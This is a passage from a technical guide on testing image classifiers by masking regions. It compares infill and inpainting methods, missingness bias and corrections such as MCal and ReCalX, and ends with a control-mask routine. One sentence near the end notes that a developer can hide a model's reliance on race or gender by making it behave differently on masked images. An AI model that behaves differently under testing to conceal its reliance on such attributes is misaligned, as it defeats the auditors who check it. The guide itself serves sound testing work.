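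On another 1,533 pictures, the researchers replaced pixels in order of their scores, again using CA-GAN, and measured how fast the log-odds fell. Maps made with CA-GAN needed the fewest pixels to produce a given fall. The researchers acknowledge that this test may favour maps made with the same inpainter. However, maps made with the other two context-dependent infills also did better than those made with fixed infills, which is harder to attribute to that bias.

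Two further measures, computed on 50,000 pictures, give conflicting results. The localisation error is the share of pictures in which a box around the map fails to match the box people drew. The saliency metric is computed by cropping the picture to the map's box, enlarging the crop and classifying it. It is lower, and so better, when the box is small and the crop still scores highly.

| Infill used in FIDO | Localisation error (%) | Saliency metric |
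|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1 | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6 | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8 | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 46.7 | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2 | 0.433 |
| CA-GAN | 57.0 | −0.021 |

CA-GAN is the worst infill by the first measure and the best by the second. Both results make sense if its maps select small regions that are enough to produce the label, because such regions don't have to cover the object. In one picture of a fish, the map included part of the net around the fish. A tester could then try pictures of nets without fish.

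### What accuracy reveals about removal

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) tested how well different infills remove an object. They cut the birds out of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, filled the holes in four ways and classified the results with an Inception-v3 network. The inpainter they used, DeepFill-v1, is the same network as CA-GAN.

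| Infill in place of the bird | Pictures still classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original picture) | 92.3 |
| Blur | 26.4 |
| Grey | 13.3 |
| Inpainter | 8.9 |
| Noise | 4.4 |

The researchers conclude that the inpainter removes distinguishing features more effectively than blur or grey. By the same reasoning, noise would be the best infill, although it leaves a bird-shaped patch in the picture. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of removal, because it can fall either when the evidence for the bird has gone or when the infill itself pushes the network towards another label.

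Even perfect removal of the bird would leave some accuracy, because a lake or a garden feeder makes some species more likely than others. Nobody has measured the accuracy that the background alone supports for these pictures, so 8.9% could be above or below it. A useful control would fill an equal area of background and leave the bird intact. Accuracy should then stay near 92.3%, and a large fall would suggest that the infill disrupts the network.

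Agarwal and Nguyen report a similar comparison for single patches on 1,000 pictures. When a 53-pixel patch lay outside the box around the object, filling it with grey changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while filling it with inpainted content changed it by 0.04. Some of the effect of grey is therefore probably unrelated to the loss of the object.

### Inpainted versions of three methods

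Agarwal and Nguyen then put the inpainter into three existing methods. For occlusion with a sliding patch and for LIME, they replaced grey with inpainted content and changed nothing else. Adding an inpainter to meaningful perturbation did not help, so they first simplified that method. Their version, MP2, drops the size and smoothness penalties and the random shifts. It starts from the whole picture and removes two mask cells at a time, choosing those with the largest gradients, until the class probability falls to chance. On 2,000 ImageNet pictures, the localisation errors were:

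| Method | Original infill (%) | Inpainter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9 | 38.95 |
| LIME | 28.05 | 26.55 |
| MP2 | 24.4 | 24.03 |

All three methods improved slightly with an inpainter. For MP2, the gain was about seven of the 2,000 pictures. Simplifying the original meaningful perturbation, which had an error of 29.35%, had helped far more. The sliding patch with an inpainter was hardly better than drawing a box around the entire picture, which gave an error of 39.7%.

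The inpainter had a larger effect on LIME's stability. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME five times per picture with different random masks and compared the resulting maps. With 50 superpixels, the average rank correlation rose from 0.57 with grey to 0.67 with the inpainter, and with 150 superpixels it rose from 0.16 to 0.38. A likely reason is that the network responds similarly to many grey-masked pictures. In a sample of 100,000, about a fifth received one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. If nearly every masked picture scores close to zero for the class under study, the scores vary too little for LIME to estimate each superpixel's effect reliably.

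Some results favoured grey infill over inpainting. When the size of the sliding patch changed, the rank correlation between maps was higher with grey (0.40) than with inpainted content (0.32). LIME was also more stable with grey on many pictures of birds and medium-sized objects.

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) later found the opposite for LIME. It ran each method ten times on 100 pictures and measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME scored 0.889, and the inpainted version by Agarwal and Nguyen scored 0.723. The two experiments used different versions of LIME, which may explain the conflict. Lindl and colleagues filled each superpixel with its own average colour, which usually changes a picture less than grey does, and they compared only the ten highest-ranked superpixels. They also note that an inpainter can fill the same superpixel differently in every mask,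 which adds variation that a fixed colour does not.

### The dispute over preservation and deletion

Chang and colleagues preferred preservation because their deletion maps contained more artefacts. They also suggested that background texture may be easier for an inpainter to generate than objects. Agarwal and Nguyen disagree, because preservation requires the inpainter to generate everything around the object, which DeepFill-v1 was not trained to do. When they tried this on 50 pictures of birds, the new backgrounds contained feathers and beaks copied from the bird. Deletion requires the inpainter to fill in a piece of background in the middle of a real scene, and those fills looked realistic.

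If the inpainter copies features such as feathers from a small preserved region into the rest of the picture, that region may seem sufficient only because of the copies. When a necessary region is deleted, the inpainter can restore the object from whatever remains of it, making the deleted region look unimportant.

Agarwal and Nguyen also cite their better scores, such as a localisation error of 24.03% against 27.9% for FIDO. This does not settle the argument, because MP2 already reached 24.4% with blur. Most of FIDO's higher error must have come from other differences between the methods, or from the measure, which penalises maps that select only a small part of the object. A fair test would run one search method with both objectives and the same inpainter. Until someone does, deletion is the safer choice with an inpainter, and anyone who uses preservation should check the completed pictures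 for copied features.

### Two regions with the same information

A more basic objection applies even to a perfect inpainter. Suppose each picture has two regions, A and B, each with the value 0 or 1. In every real picture the two values are equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. The classifier's score is the value of A, so the classifier never uses B.

Take a picture in which both are 1. To remove A, a conditional infill looks at B, concludes that A must be 1 and puts it back. The score stays at 1, so the drop is 0. A marginal infill ignores B and draws A from its overall distribution, which gives 0 half the time. The average score is then 0.5, and so is the drop. The scores for all four masks are:

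| Regions kept | Conditional infill | Marginal infill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

With conditional infill, whichever region appears first raises the score by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.25. With marginal infill, A adds 0.5 in either order and B adds nothing, so the values are 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

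Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue for marginal infill. A feature that the program never uses should get a score of zero, and conditional infill breaks this rule. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into a program. The features may depend on one another, but an experimenter can set each input independently. To find out what an input does, the experimenter sets it and leaves the others at their usual distribution, as marginal infill does. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues consider marginal averages the correct definition.

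They also tested both kinds of infill on linear models, where they defined an input's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average. Marginal values came closer to this than conditional values did. But the formula doesn't depend on the other inputs, so using it already assumes the marginal view, and the experiment illustrates their argument more than it supports it.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional infill. Marginal infill creates combinations that never occur, such as A = 0 with B = 1, and a network may behave erratically on them because it was never trained on them. In one experiment, they trained outlier detectors on artificial data with 20 features. Outliers broke the usual pattern only in the first five. With marginal infill, those five features did not receive the highest Shapley values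 in a quarter of cases when the data had little noise, and in two thirds when it had the most. Such errors were far less common with conditional infill.

Marginal values can also hide a model's dependence on the information in a feature. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its direct use of sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, but the new network's marginal value for sex was zero. It could still infer sex from other inputs. The conditional values were similar for both networks because these values measure how much the information in a feature matters, whichever input supplies it.

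*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which uses knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world. It separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. In the example, B would get 0.25 if it caused A, and 0 if A caused B or if both had a common cause. Regions of a photograph usually have a common cause, the scene in front of the camera, so for pictures this approach will often agree with marginal infill.

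### Which infill a tester needs

The choice of infill depends on whether one region could appear without the other when the classifier is in use. In the dataset where polar bears are the only animals on snow, suppose a classifier looks only at the snow. If a tester removes the snow, a good conditional inpainter will put snow back under the bear, so the score will not change and the tester will miss the shortcut. An infill that ignores the bear, such as ground from other photographs, would expose it. Polar bears also live in zoos, so the classifier needs to be tested on bears on grass.

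Conditional infill is the better choice when a tester wants to know whether a prediction depends on a piece of information, such as a person's sex, regardless of which pixels reveal it. It is also better when the odd combinations could never occur in practice, because the tester would learn little from a failure on such a picture.

With A and B, conditional infill cannot distinguish a classifier that reads A from one that reads B, because the two classifiers agree on every real picture. Marginal infill can, so it is useful to run both. A region with a drop of 0 under conditional infill and 0.5 under marginal infill probably matters to the classifier but has a duplicate elsewhere in the picture. The marginal fill could also have caused the drop by creating a visible seam, so it is worth trying several marginal fills.

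In *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) raise the related objection that a plausible fill may resemble the original so closely that the region's contribution seems smaller than it is. They take their fills from a generated image of a contrasting class, such as a healthy version of a diseased chest X-ray.

### The cost of newer inpainters

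Many current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Each step needs a pass through a large network, so filling many images is slow. Lindl and colleagues ruled out diffusion for this reason, since LIME typically uses about 1,000 masked pictures per explanation. Their version of LIME, called LILI, uses LaMa, a 27-million-parameter network that fills a gap in a single pass. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LILI, compared with 4 for ordinary LIME and 9 for the version with DeepFill.

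*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, to examine a network that finds harbour seals in drone photographs. Removing the seals from one picture took 3.0 seconds with rectangular masks and 4.5 seconds with precise outlines. At 3 seconds per fill, 1,000 fills would take 50 minutes. The researchers instead made one removal per picture, and they recommend such edits for validation and for investigating failures, not for routine use.

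Newer inpainters produce more natural pictures. Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal features for real and altered pictures (lower is better). LaMa scored 6.7, but DeepFill, an older inpainter, scored 56.5, which is worse than the 30.5 for flat patches of average colour. By this measure, using an inpainter does not guarantee realistic results.

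LILI also did better on the saliency metric, averaging −1.82 against −1.63 for LIME. The test covered only 100 pictures, and the gain was small compared with the variation between them.

### Objects painted back in

In one example from Lindl and colleagues, the mask covered three rose hips but left a few edge pixels visible. LaMa painted the rose hips back in from these remnants, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. Widening the mask by 8 pixels solved the problem. Over the 100 pictures, however, widening it by 3 pixels gave the best average result and 8 pixels did worse, perhaps because wide margins also remove parts of the neighbouring superpixels.

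The outline of a mask can reveal what the object was even when none of its pixels remain. In *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe mask-shape bias, in which a diffusion model relies on the outline and generates something of that shape, sometimes the object it was supposed to remove. They also describe mask hallucination, in which unrelated objects appear in the gap. To address these problems, they train the model to give similar results for the original mask, a widened one and a reshaped one. Testers who cannot retrain an inpainter can still replace a tight outline with a rectangle, but this removes more of the surroundings.

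According to *EraseLoRA* (2025), recent removal methods also often mistake other objects in the picture for background and generate more of them. If a picture contains two dogs and the tester removes one, the method may fill the gap with another dog.

An inpainter may redraw the removed object. Whether this is an error depends on what "remove" means. If it means hiding a region, the inpainter should often restore the object. If it means showing the scene without the object, the tester needs an object-removal tool, which avoids filling the region with the object even when the object is the most plausible content. A report should therefore name the inpainter and any text prompt, and state how far the tester widened the mask.

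The seal experiment shows how hard these cases are to interpret. In 36 of 44 pictures, the network found no seals after the removal. In the other eight it still found seals, with an average confidence of about 0.59, inferred from the published average over all 44. The network may have responded to the surroundings, or Stable Diffusion may have painted something seal-like. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude from the 36 successes that the network relies on the seals' shape. But they removed the whole animal, so the result fits equally well with reliance on its colour or texture.

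### The inpainter's own biases

An inpainter can only generate what it has learned. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), which uses Stable Diffusion to grade explanations, reports that the model fails to capture some ImageNet classes, especially fine-grained ones. The model also has difficulty with isolated pixels, and when prompted to paint a particular class into more than half of a picture, it often just adds another object. These limits would affect a search like FIDO, whose first masks remove about half of the pixels at random, as well as preservation searches, which may have to fill 90% of a picture or more.

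The best inpainter also varies with the subject. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues compared four inpainters by eye on the drone photographs and found that Stable Diffusion was the most reliable, while LaMa's fills were often unrealistic or incomplete. Yuan and colleagues tested inpainters on 300 pictures with known correct results, and LaMa came closer to those results than two diffusion models did. Even a good inpainter may be unstable. When the seal researchers asked for boats in place of seals, the network detected no seal in one result but detected a seal with a confidence of 0.45 in another that looked similar.

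Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, show how to check for such biases. They used Google's image generator Nano Banana 2 to remove one object at a time from pictures, and measured how much models' descriptions of the pictures changed. Two people checked each removal, and the researchers excluded objects that covered more than 30% of the picture. The researchers then repeated all 1,306 removals with MAT, an inpainter of a different design. Their main findings held, including that the models give more weight to an object's size than people do.

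Wen and colleagues also looked for changes outside the mask. For example, when Nano Banana 2 removed a television, it also removed the pink glow of the television's lights from the wall. Across all the pictures, such changes were only weakly related to the size of the object (a correlation of −0.17), so they could not explain the finding about size. Someone testing a classifier can avoid these changes by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask. In the television picture, this would restore the glow, which the classifier might use as a clue.

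## Detecting and correcting predictions caused by the infill

Filling a gap always adds something to the picture, whether a black square or a painted seal. Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a classifier's predictions caused by the infill rather than by the loss of the removed content. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example from medicine. A vision transformer found a tumour in a brain scan, but its prediction changed to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible.

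### Measuring the shift

One flipped label could be an accident. To detect a systematic shift, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the network predicts each class on clean pictures and on randomly masked ones. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(c) × ln[p(c) / q(c)]

where p(c) is the share of masked pictures that get label c, q(c) is the share of clean pictures that get it, and the sum runs over all classes. D is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart.

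Suppose a network labels 100 clean scans, 50 as "tumour" and 50 as "healthy". With random black patches, it labels the same scans as 10 and 90. Then

D = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.16 + 0.53 = 0.37

A milder shift, to 40 and 60, would give 0.02.

D can miss a serious problem. If masking turns 25 tumour scans into "healthy" and 25 healthy scans into "tumour", the shares stay at 50 and 50 and D is 0, although half of the labels have changed. D can also rise when the infill has not misled the network. If the patches completely hide the tumour in 20 of the scans, a faultless network might classify those scans as healthy, which gives 30 tumour and 70 healthy labels and a D of 0.08. The test should therefore also count individual flips and use masks that leave the important content in view.

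With a thousand classes and a modest number of pictures, some classes never appear among the clean predictions, and D becomes infinite if one of them appears after masking. Jain and colleagues instead report the entropy of the predicted classes, which is high when predictions spread over many classes and low when they concentrate in a few. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over K classes, D equals ln K minus the entropy after masking, so D rises by the same amount that entropy falls.

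### How black patches changed a ResNet's predictions

Jain and colleagues took 10,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set and cut each into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They removed patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first, using the same ranking for two networks of similar size. They blacked out the patches for a ResNet-50 and left out their tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

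When half of the patches were removed at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's stayed spread over the classes. The ResNet also changed its label quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which is hard to explain by lost content. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, most of its new labels had little to do with the original ones. For one picture of a flatworm, the ResNet predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. The transformer predicted "flatworm" every time except once, when it predicted "sea slug".

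*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) gives further evidence that the pattern of masked patches matters. A ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all degrees of masking from an untouched picture to a fully black one, was 0.340 when the most salient patches were masked first and 0.181 when patches were masked in random order. The opposite result would be expected if only the lost content mattered. The likely explanation is that salient patches lie close together and leave one large gap, while scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword.

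Jain and colleagues found the same bias in ResNet-18, Inception-v3 and VGG16, and also when they removed superpixels instead of squares. The bias was weaker for very large patches, so a tester who has to use a flat colour should prefer a few large masks to many small ones.

One of their experiments resembles the removal of the dog's owner. They trained a ResNet and a transformer to list the objects in a photograph, then removed the people from 21,634 photographs, leaving intact any area that belonged to another object. The ResNet's list of the other objects changed more than the transformer's. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because a person is a useful clue to what else is in a scene, but the difference between the networks suggests that the black areas also contributed.

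### LIME and the removal test

The bias carries over to explanations because LIME fits its weights to the model's scores on masked pictures. This is probably why the ResNet's LIME explanations under eight infill colours agreed with each other barely more than random ones did. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but this isn't evidence that they are right, because the transformer drops the masked tokens and so the infill colour cannot affect its scores.

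A more demanding check is the top-k removal test, in which the tester removes the k highest-ranked patches and sees how often the label changes. A good explanation should change it quickly. For each network, Jain and colleagues compared four rankings:

- LIME's ranking for that network
- LIME's ranking for a network of the same design trained with a different random seed
- LIME's ranking for the other design
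- a random ranking

On the ResNet, all four rankings changed the label at about the same rate, so the random ranking did as well as the others. On the transformer, its own ranking did best and its twin's came second, while the ResNet's ranking and the random one changed few labels. Masks from Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbation, tested only on the ResNet, also did no better than random.

This result may mean that the ResNet's explanations are worthless, or that they are reasonable but the test can't show it, because black patches change the label wherever they fall. The test alone isn't enough to tell which is true. In either case, a label change after blacking out the "important" patches is evidence for the explanation only if random patches of the same size change the label less often.

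### Leaving out a transformer's tokens

The program drops a region by deleting that region's tokens before the first self-attention layer. This requires no infill or training, but the tester needs access to the code that runs the network to make a small change to it.

A related technique, attention masking, leaves the tokens in place but stops the network from using them. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses it to remove parts of the input to a model that answers questions about pictures, on the grounds that black pixels still carry information. But if an earlier part of a model has mixed information between patches, the remaining tokens may carry information from the masked ones.

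Dropping tokens also limits the shape of the removed region. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of its patch falls inside the mask. A square of 28 by 28 pixels can touch nine patches, in which case the network loses 2,304 pixels instead of 784. Gradient-based searches such as meaningful perturbation cannot use the technique, because they need masks that change gradually and a token is either present or absent.

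The evidence doesn't support the claim in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias. The paper shows masked pictures that transformers classify correctly and a ResNet-50 does not. But Jain and colleagues found that their transformer had much less bias than the ResNet even with black patches. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further, but much of the advantage came from the network itself. Sridhar and colleagues gave a transformer attention masks and found a divergence of 0.140 on brain scans, slightly worse than the 0.118 with black patches. Their average includes scans with up to 15 of every 16 patches missing, where the tumour is often gone, so some of that divergence may be a correct response.

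### Retraining on masked images

Networks handle masked pictures poorly partly because they weren't trained on any. Jain and colleagues therefore retrained both networks on pictures with a random half of the patches removed. The retrained ResNet kept predicting the same label much longer as patches were removed. In the removal test, its own LIME ranking now did better than the other three. Retraining changed the transformer's behavior little.

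This approach requires a full training run, which took about 20 hours on four graphics processors for the ResNet-50. The tester also needs the training data, and training produces a different network.

Retraining helps most when the test uses the same infill as the training. Some developers already add grey rectangles to their training pictures to improve accuracy. Balasubramanian and Feizi took a ResNet-50 trained this way and masked irregular segments of pictures in random order. Its average accuracy was 0.708 with grey infill and 0.534 with black. A tester should find out how the developers trained a network before choosing a fixed colour for the infill.

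Even a network trained with grey rectangles can use the outline of a mask to predict the object beneath it, for example by labelling a grey patch shaped like sunglasses "sunglasses". To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects with masks of exactly the same shape, then cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner of the picture. The quarters cover the same area but no longer have the object's shape. They compared accuracy with the two kinds of mask across several infill techniques. An ordinary ResNet-50 relied on the outline for classes such as sunglasses and obelisks, and the network trained with grey rectangles still did for some classes, including sunglasses. A tester who covers the sunglasses and still gets the label "sunglasses" might wrongly conclude that the network relies on the face around them.

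The infill's colour can cause the opposite mistake, leading the tester to underestimate how much the surroundings contribute. With black infill, the network often labelled a prairie grouse a "black grouse", much as a white stork was labelled a black stork in the BEN experiment.

### Masking inside a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi propose a way to keep the weights of a convolutional network and still ignore the removed region. Their technique, layer masking, carries the mask through the network along with the picture:

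1. Before each convolution, fill the masked cells next to the edge of the gap with the average of their visible neighbours, and continue inwards until the border is as wide as the filter.
2. Apply the convolution as usual.
3. Update the mask so that an output counts as visible if at least one visible input contributed to it.
4. When the network finally averages each map into one number, divide by the visible share, so that a large gap doesn't shrink the result.

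The border prevents false edges. For example, a filter that subtracts each value from the one to its right returns −0.8 between a pixel of 0.8 and a black gap, as if the scene had a sharp edge there. If the border value is also 0.8, the filter returns 0. When Balasubramanian and Feizi filled the border with zeros instead, most of the benefit disappeared.

The table gives the accuracy for five networks, averaged over all degrees of masking, when 16-pixel patches go in random order:

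| Network | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| DenseNet | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.477 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 0.272 | 0.621 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |
| ResNet-50 trained with grey rectangles | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |

Layer masking is clearly better for the ordinary ResNet-50 and for DenseNet. Grey infill is better for the other three networks, all of which were trained on images with grey areas. Layer masking's advantage also depends on the shape of the masks. With irregular segments, DenseNet scored 0.456 with either method.

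Layer masking requires no training, but it does require rewriting every layer that uses more than one pixel at a time. A tester who can only send images to a network and read its outputs cannot use it.

### Correcting the outputs with MCal

Sridhar and colleagues leave the picture and the network alone and correct the outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the logits z of a masked picture and replaces them with

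R(z) = Wz + b

where b adds a constant to each class and W, a square table of weights, lets each new logit depend on all the old ones. A function of this form is called affine. With m classes there are m² + m numbers to fit, which is only 20 for four classes.

In one illustration of MCal, a network assigns a masked scan a 70% probability of being healthy and a 30% probability of showing a tumour. MCal changes these to 40% and 60%. Subtracting 1.25 from the logit for "healthy" would be enough to make this change.

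To find W and b, a program collects pairs of clean and masked pictures. For each pair, the loss is −ln of the corrected confidence in the label that the network gave the clean picture. In the illustration, if that label was "tumour", the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.51. The loss is convex in W and b, so any minimum the search finds is the best affine correction for those pairs. Each fit took at most five seconds in the paper's experiments on training set size.

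The bias depends on how much of the picture is masked, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of masking. For pictures, they used 16 levels, from no masking to 15/16 of the picture masked.

They tested MCal on three kinds of medical data: pictures (a vision transformer with black patches), exam questions (the language model Llama 3.1 with missing words) and tables (XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, with missing values). The submission version of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* gives these divergences, where lower is better:

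| Dataset | No correction | Other infill | Retraining | Built-in masking | Temperature | Platt | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.157 | 0.095 | 0.0009 |
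| MedMCQA (questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.781 | 0.113 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.106 | 0.092 | 0.0034 |

For pictures, "other infill" means the average colour. "Built-in masking" means attention masks or XGBoost's own treatment of missing values. "Temperature" divides all logits by one number, while "Platt" gives each class its own scale and constant.

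On brain MRI, retraining's divergence is one eleventh of MCal's. In the two-class example, the uncorrected divergence of 0.118 is equivalent to a shift from 50/50 to about 26/74. MCal brings this back to about 44/56, and retraining to 48/52. On chest X-rays, MCal's divergence is a third of retraining's, and on breast tissue a fifth. The average colour was worse than black on two of the three picture datasets, so it isn't a safe substitute.

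MCal also has the lowest figure in every other row. On MedQA, retraining did slightly worse than no correction, and only attention masking came close to MCal. On MedMCQA, the next best method, Platt, left over ten times as much divergence. On PhysioNet, MCal narrowly beat retraining. MCal's advantage was largest on Breast Cancer, and on CTG its figure was half that of retraining. On both datasets, XGBoost's own handling of missing values made the bias worse.

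The comparison with retraining slightly favors MCal, because MCal used a separate correction for each degree of masking, while a single retrained network had to handle them all. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal correction for all degrees typically does worse than retraining.

The temperature column looks odd. Dividing all logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest, so this column should match the uncorrected one. It does for the three tables. The small differences for pictures could come from new random masks, but the gap between 0.781 and 0.189 on MedMCQA is too large for that and may reflect an error or a negative temperature.

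MCal's training target is a more serious concern for testers. The target is the label of the unmasked picture, even when the mask hides the whole tumour, so the corrected output is a best guess at that label and may differ from what the network would predict for a scan without the tumour. A tester looking for a necessary region checks whether hiding it changes the label, and the correction may prevent that change. MCal is therefore better suited to testing whether a region preserves the label.

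Sridhar and colleagues also have not tested MCal on an image dataset with many classes. For ImageNet's thousand classes, W and b contain 1,001,000 parameters, and a correction with that many parameters can fit its training images perfectly without improving predictions on new ones. They suggest using only the diagonal of W, which leaves 2,000 parameters along with b. MCal also needs the logits, which many commercial services do not provide.

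### Matching confidence to accuracy

Masking can make a network's confidence unreliable even when the predicted label stays the same. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that masking images disrupts this match, which matters for any attribution map computed by adding up changes in confidence.

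Decker and colleagues' remedy, ReCalX, divides the logits by a temperature T before the last step turns them into confidences, and uses a different T for each level of masking. If a network's logits for two classes differ by 2, it is 88% confident in the higher one. If such predictions are right only 73% of the time when half the picture is masked, T = 2 lowers the confidence to 73%. ReCalX needs few labelled pictures. Decker and colleagues used 200 and masked each one in ten ways at every level.

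The table shows the calibration error at the worst level of masking, with zero as the infill. SigLIP is a model that matches pictures to written labels.

| Network | No correction | One temperature from clean pictures | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

A temperature chosen on clean pictures made the vision transformer's results worse. Filling the removed regions with blur caused much smaller errors than filling them with zero in three of the networks, but for the ResNet50 the error was just as large (0.416).

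Decker and colleagues also prove why this matters. They measure how much a set of visible regions improves predictions on average, compared with a fully masked picture, and show that

measured improvement = baseline bias + information about the true label − calibration error

The baseline bias is the distance between the true class frequencies and the network's output for a fully masked picture. A region can therefore carry plenty of information and still seem useless if the network's confidence is badly calibrated. The theorem for single pictures is much weaker. Even with no calibration error, it guarantees only that, with 95% probability, the mean squared error of the attributions is below 4.9, which is no real restriction when the scores are probabilities. The experiments are better evidence. After the correction, maps from LIME, Kernel SHAP and single-region removal on 200 pictures changed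 less when the pictures were altered slightly.

ReCalX suits attribution maps, but it can't correct a label that masking has flipped. If the network classifies a masked flatworm as "crossword puzzle", ReCalX can only lower the network's confidence in that label, because scaling by a temperature never changes the order of the classes.

### Is the corrected model still the model under test?

A tester has to report on a particular network. Jain and colleagues object that a retrained network is only a surrogate for it, as do Balasubramanian and Feizi. The retrained network may rely on different regions than the original, even if both give the same labels to ordinary pictures. Correcting the outputs raises a similar worry, because the tester no longer reports what the network returned.

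The best reply is that training alone doesn't define what a network does with an incomplete picture, as Covert and colleagues pointed out, so someone has to add a rule for the missing part. Black infill is one such rule, and correcting the logits is another. Since the network has no original behaviour on incomplete pictures for the correction to distort, the choice between rules depends on which one has the least effect of its own on the prediction.

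This reply works for corrections that don't change the network's behaviour on complete pictures. Dropped tokens, layer masking, MCal and ReCalX all meet that condition if the tester applies them only to masked pictures. ReCalX also keeps every label, even on masked pictures. The reply does not cover retraining, which changes how the network behaves on complete pictures. A retrained network can suggest which regions to test, but the tester has to confirm the finding on the original network, preferably with complete and realistic pictures. The problem disappears only if the developer uses the retrained network in the product.

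None of these corrections protects against deliberate deception, because a developer can hide a model's reliance on an attribute such as race or gender by making the model behave differently on masked images.

### A routine with control masks

Before trusting any removal result, a tester can measure how much the infill alone changes the prediction. This requires control masks, which cover regions that should not matter. Agarwal and Nguyen's grey patches outside the object's box were such controls.

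1. **Choose the controls.** For each picture, move the test mask to a plain area away from the object, such as a wall or the sky. This keeps the mask's area, outline and number of pieces the same. If the object leaves no room, use another picture. A few hundred pictures are enough to reveal a large bias.
2. **Run both masks with the same infill.** Apply the same correction to both, if there is one, and record the label and the score each time.
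3. **Count the flips.** Suppose the test masks change the label in 60 of 200 pictures. If the controls change it in 4, most of the 60 probably reflect the removed content. If they change it in 45, most of the 60 could have happened wherever the mask fell. A paired test, which compares the two masks picture by picture, can show whether the remaining difference is more than chance.
4. **Compare the scores as well.** Blacking out the dog's owner lowered the score for "dog" by 0.3. If blacking out an equally large piece of wall lowers it by 0.25, the owner's 0.3 means little, even though neither mask changed the label.
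5. **List the classes that gain.** Flips towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" or a black-coloured relative of the right class point to the infill. With only a few classes, compute D for the control pictures, where little relevant content is missing.
6. **Stop if control flips are common.** As a rule of thumb, more than 5% of the control pictures, or more than a quarter of the number of test flips, is too many. Change the infill, use fewer and larger masks, or apply one of the corrections, and then start again with the controls.

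Control flips may also be frequent because the network relies on the background, as the polar bear classifier relies on snow. Repeating the controls with a very different infill helps to distinguish this from an effect of the infill. If the flips occur with black but not with similar background from another photograph, the black patches probably caused them. If they occur with every infill, including natural-looking ones, the network may be using the background as a shortcut, and the background is the next region to test.

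## Checking an explanation before testing with it

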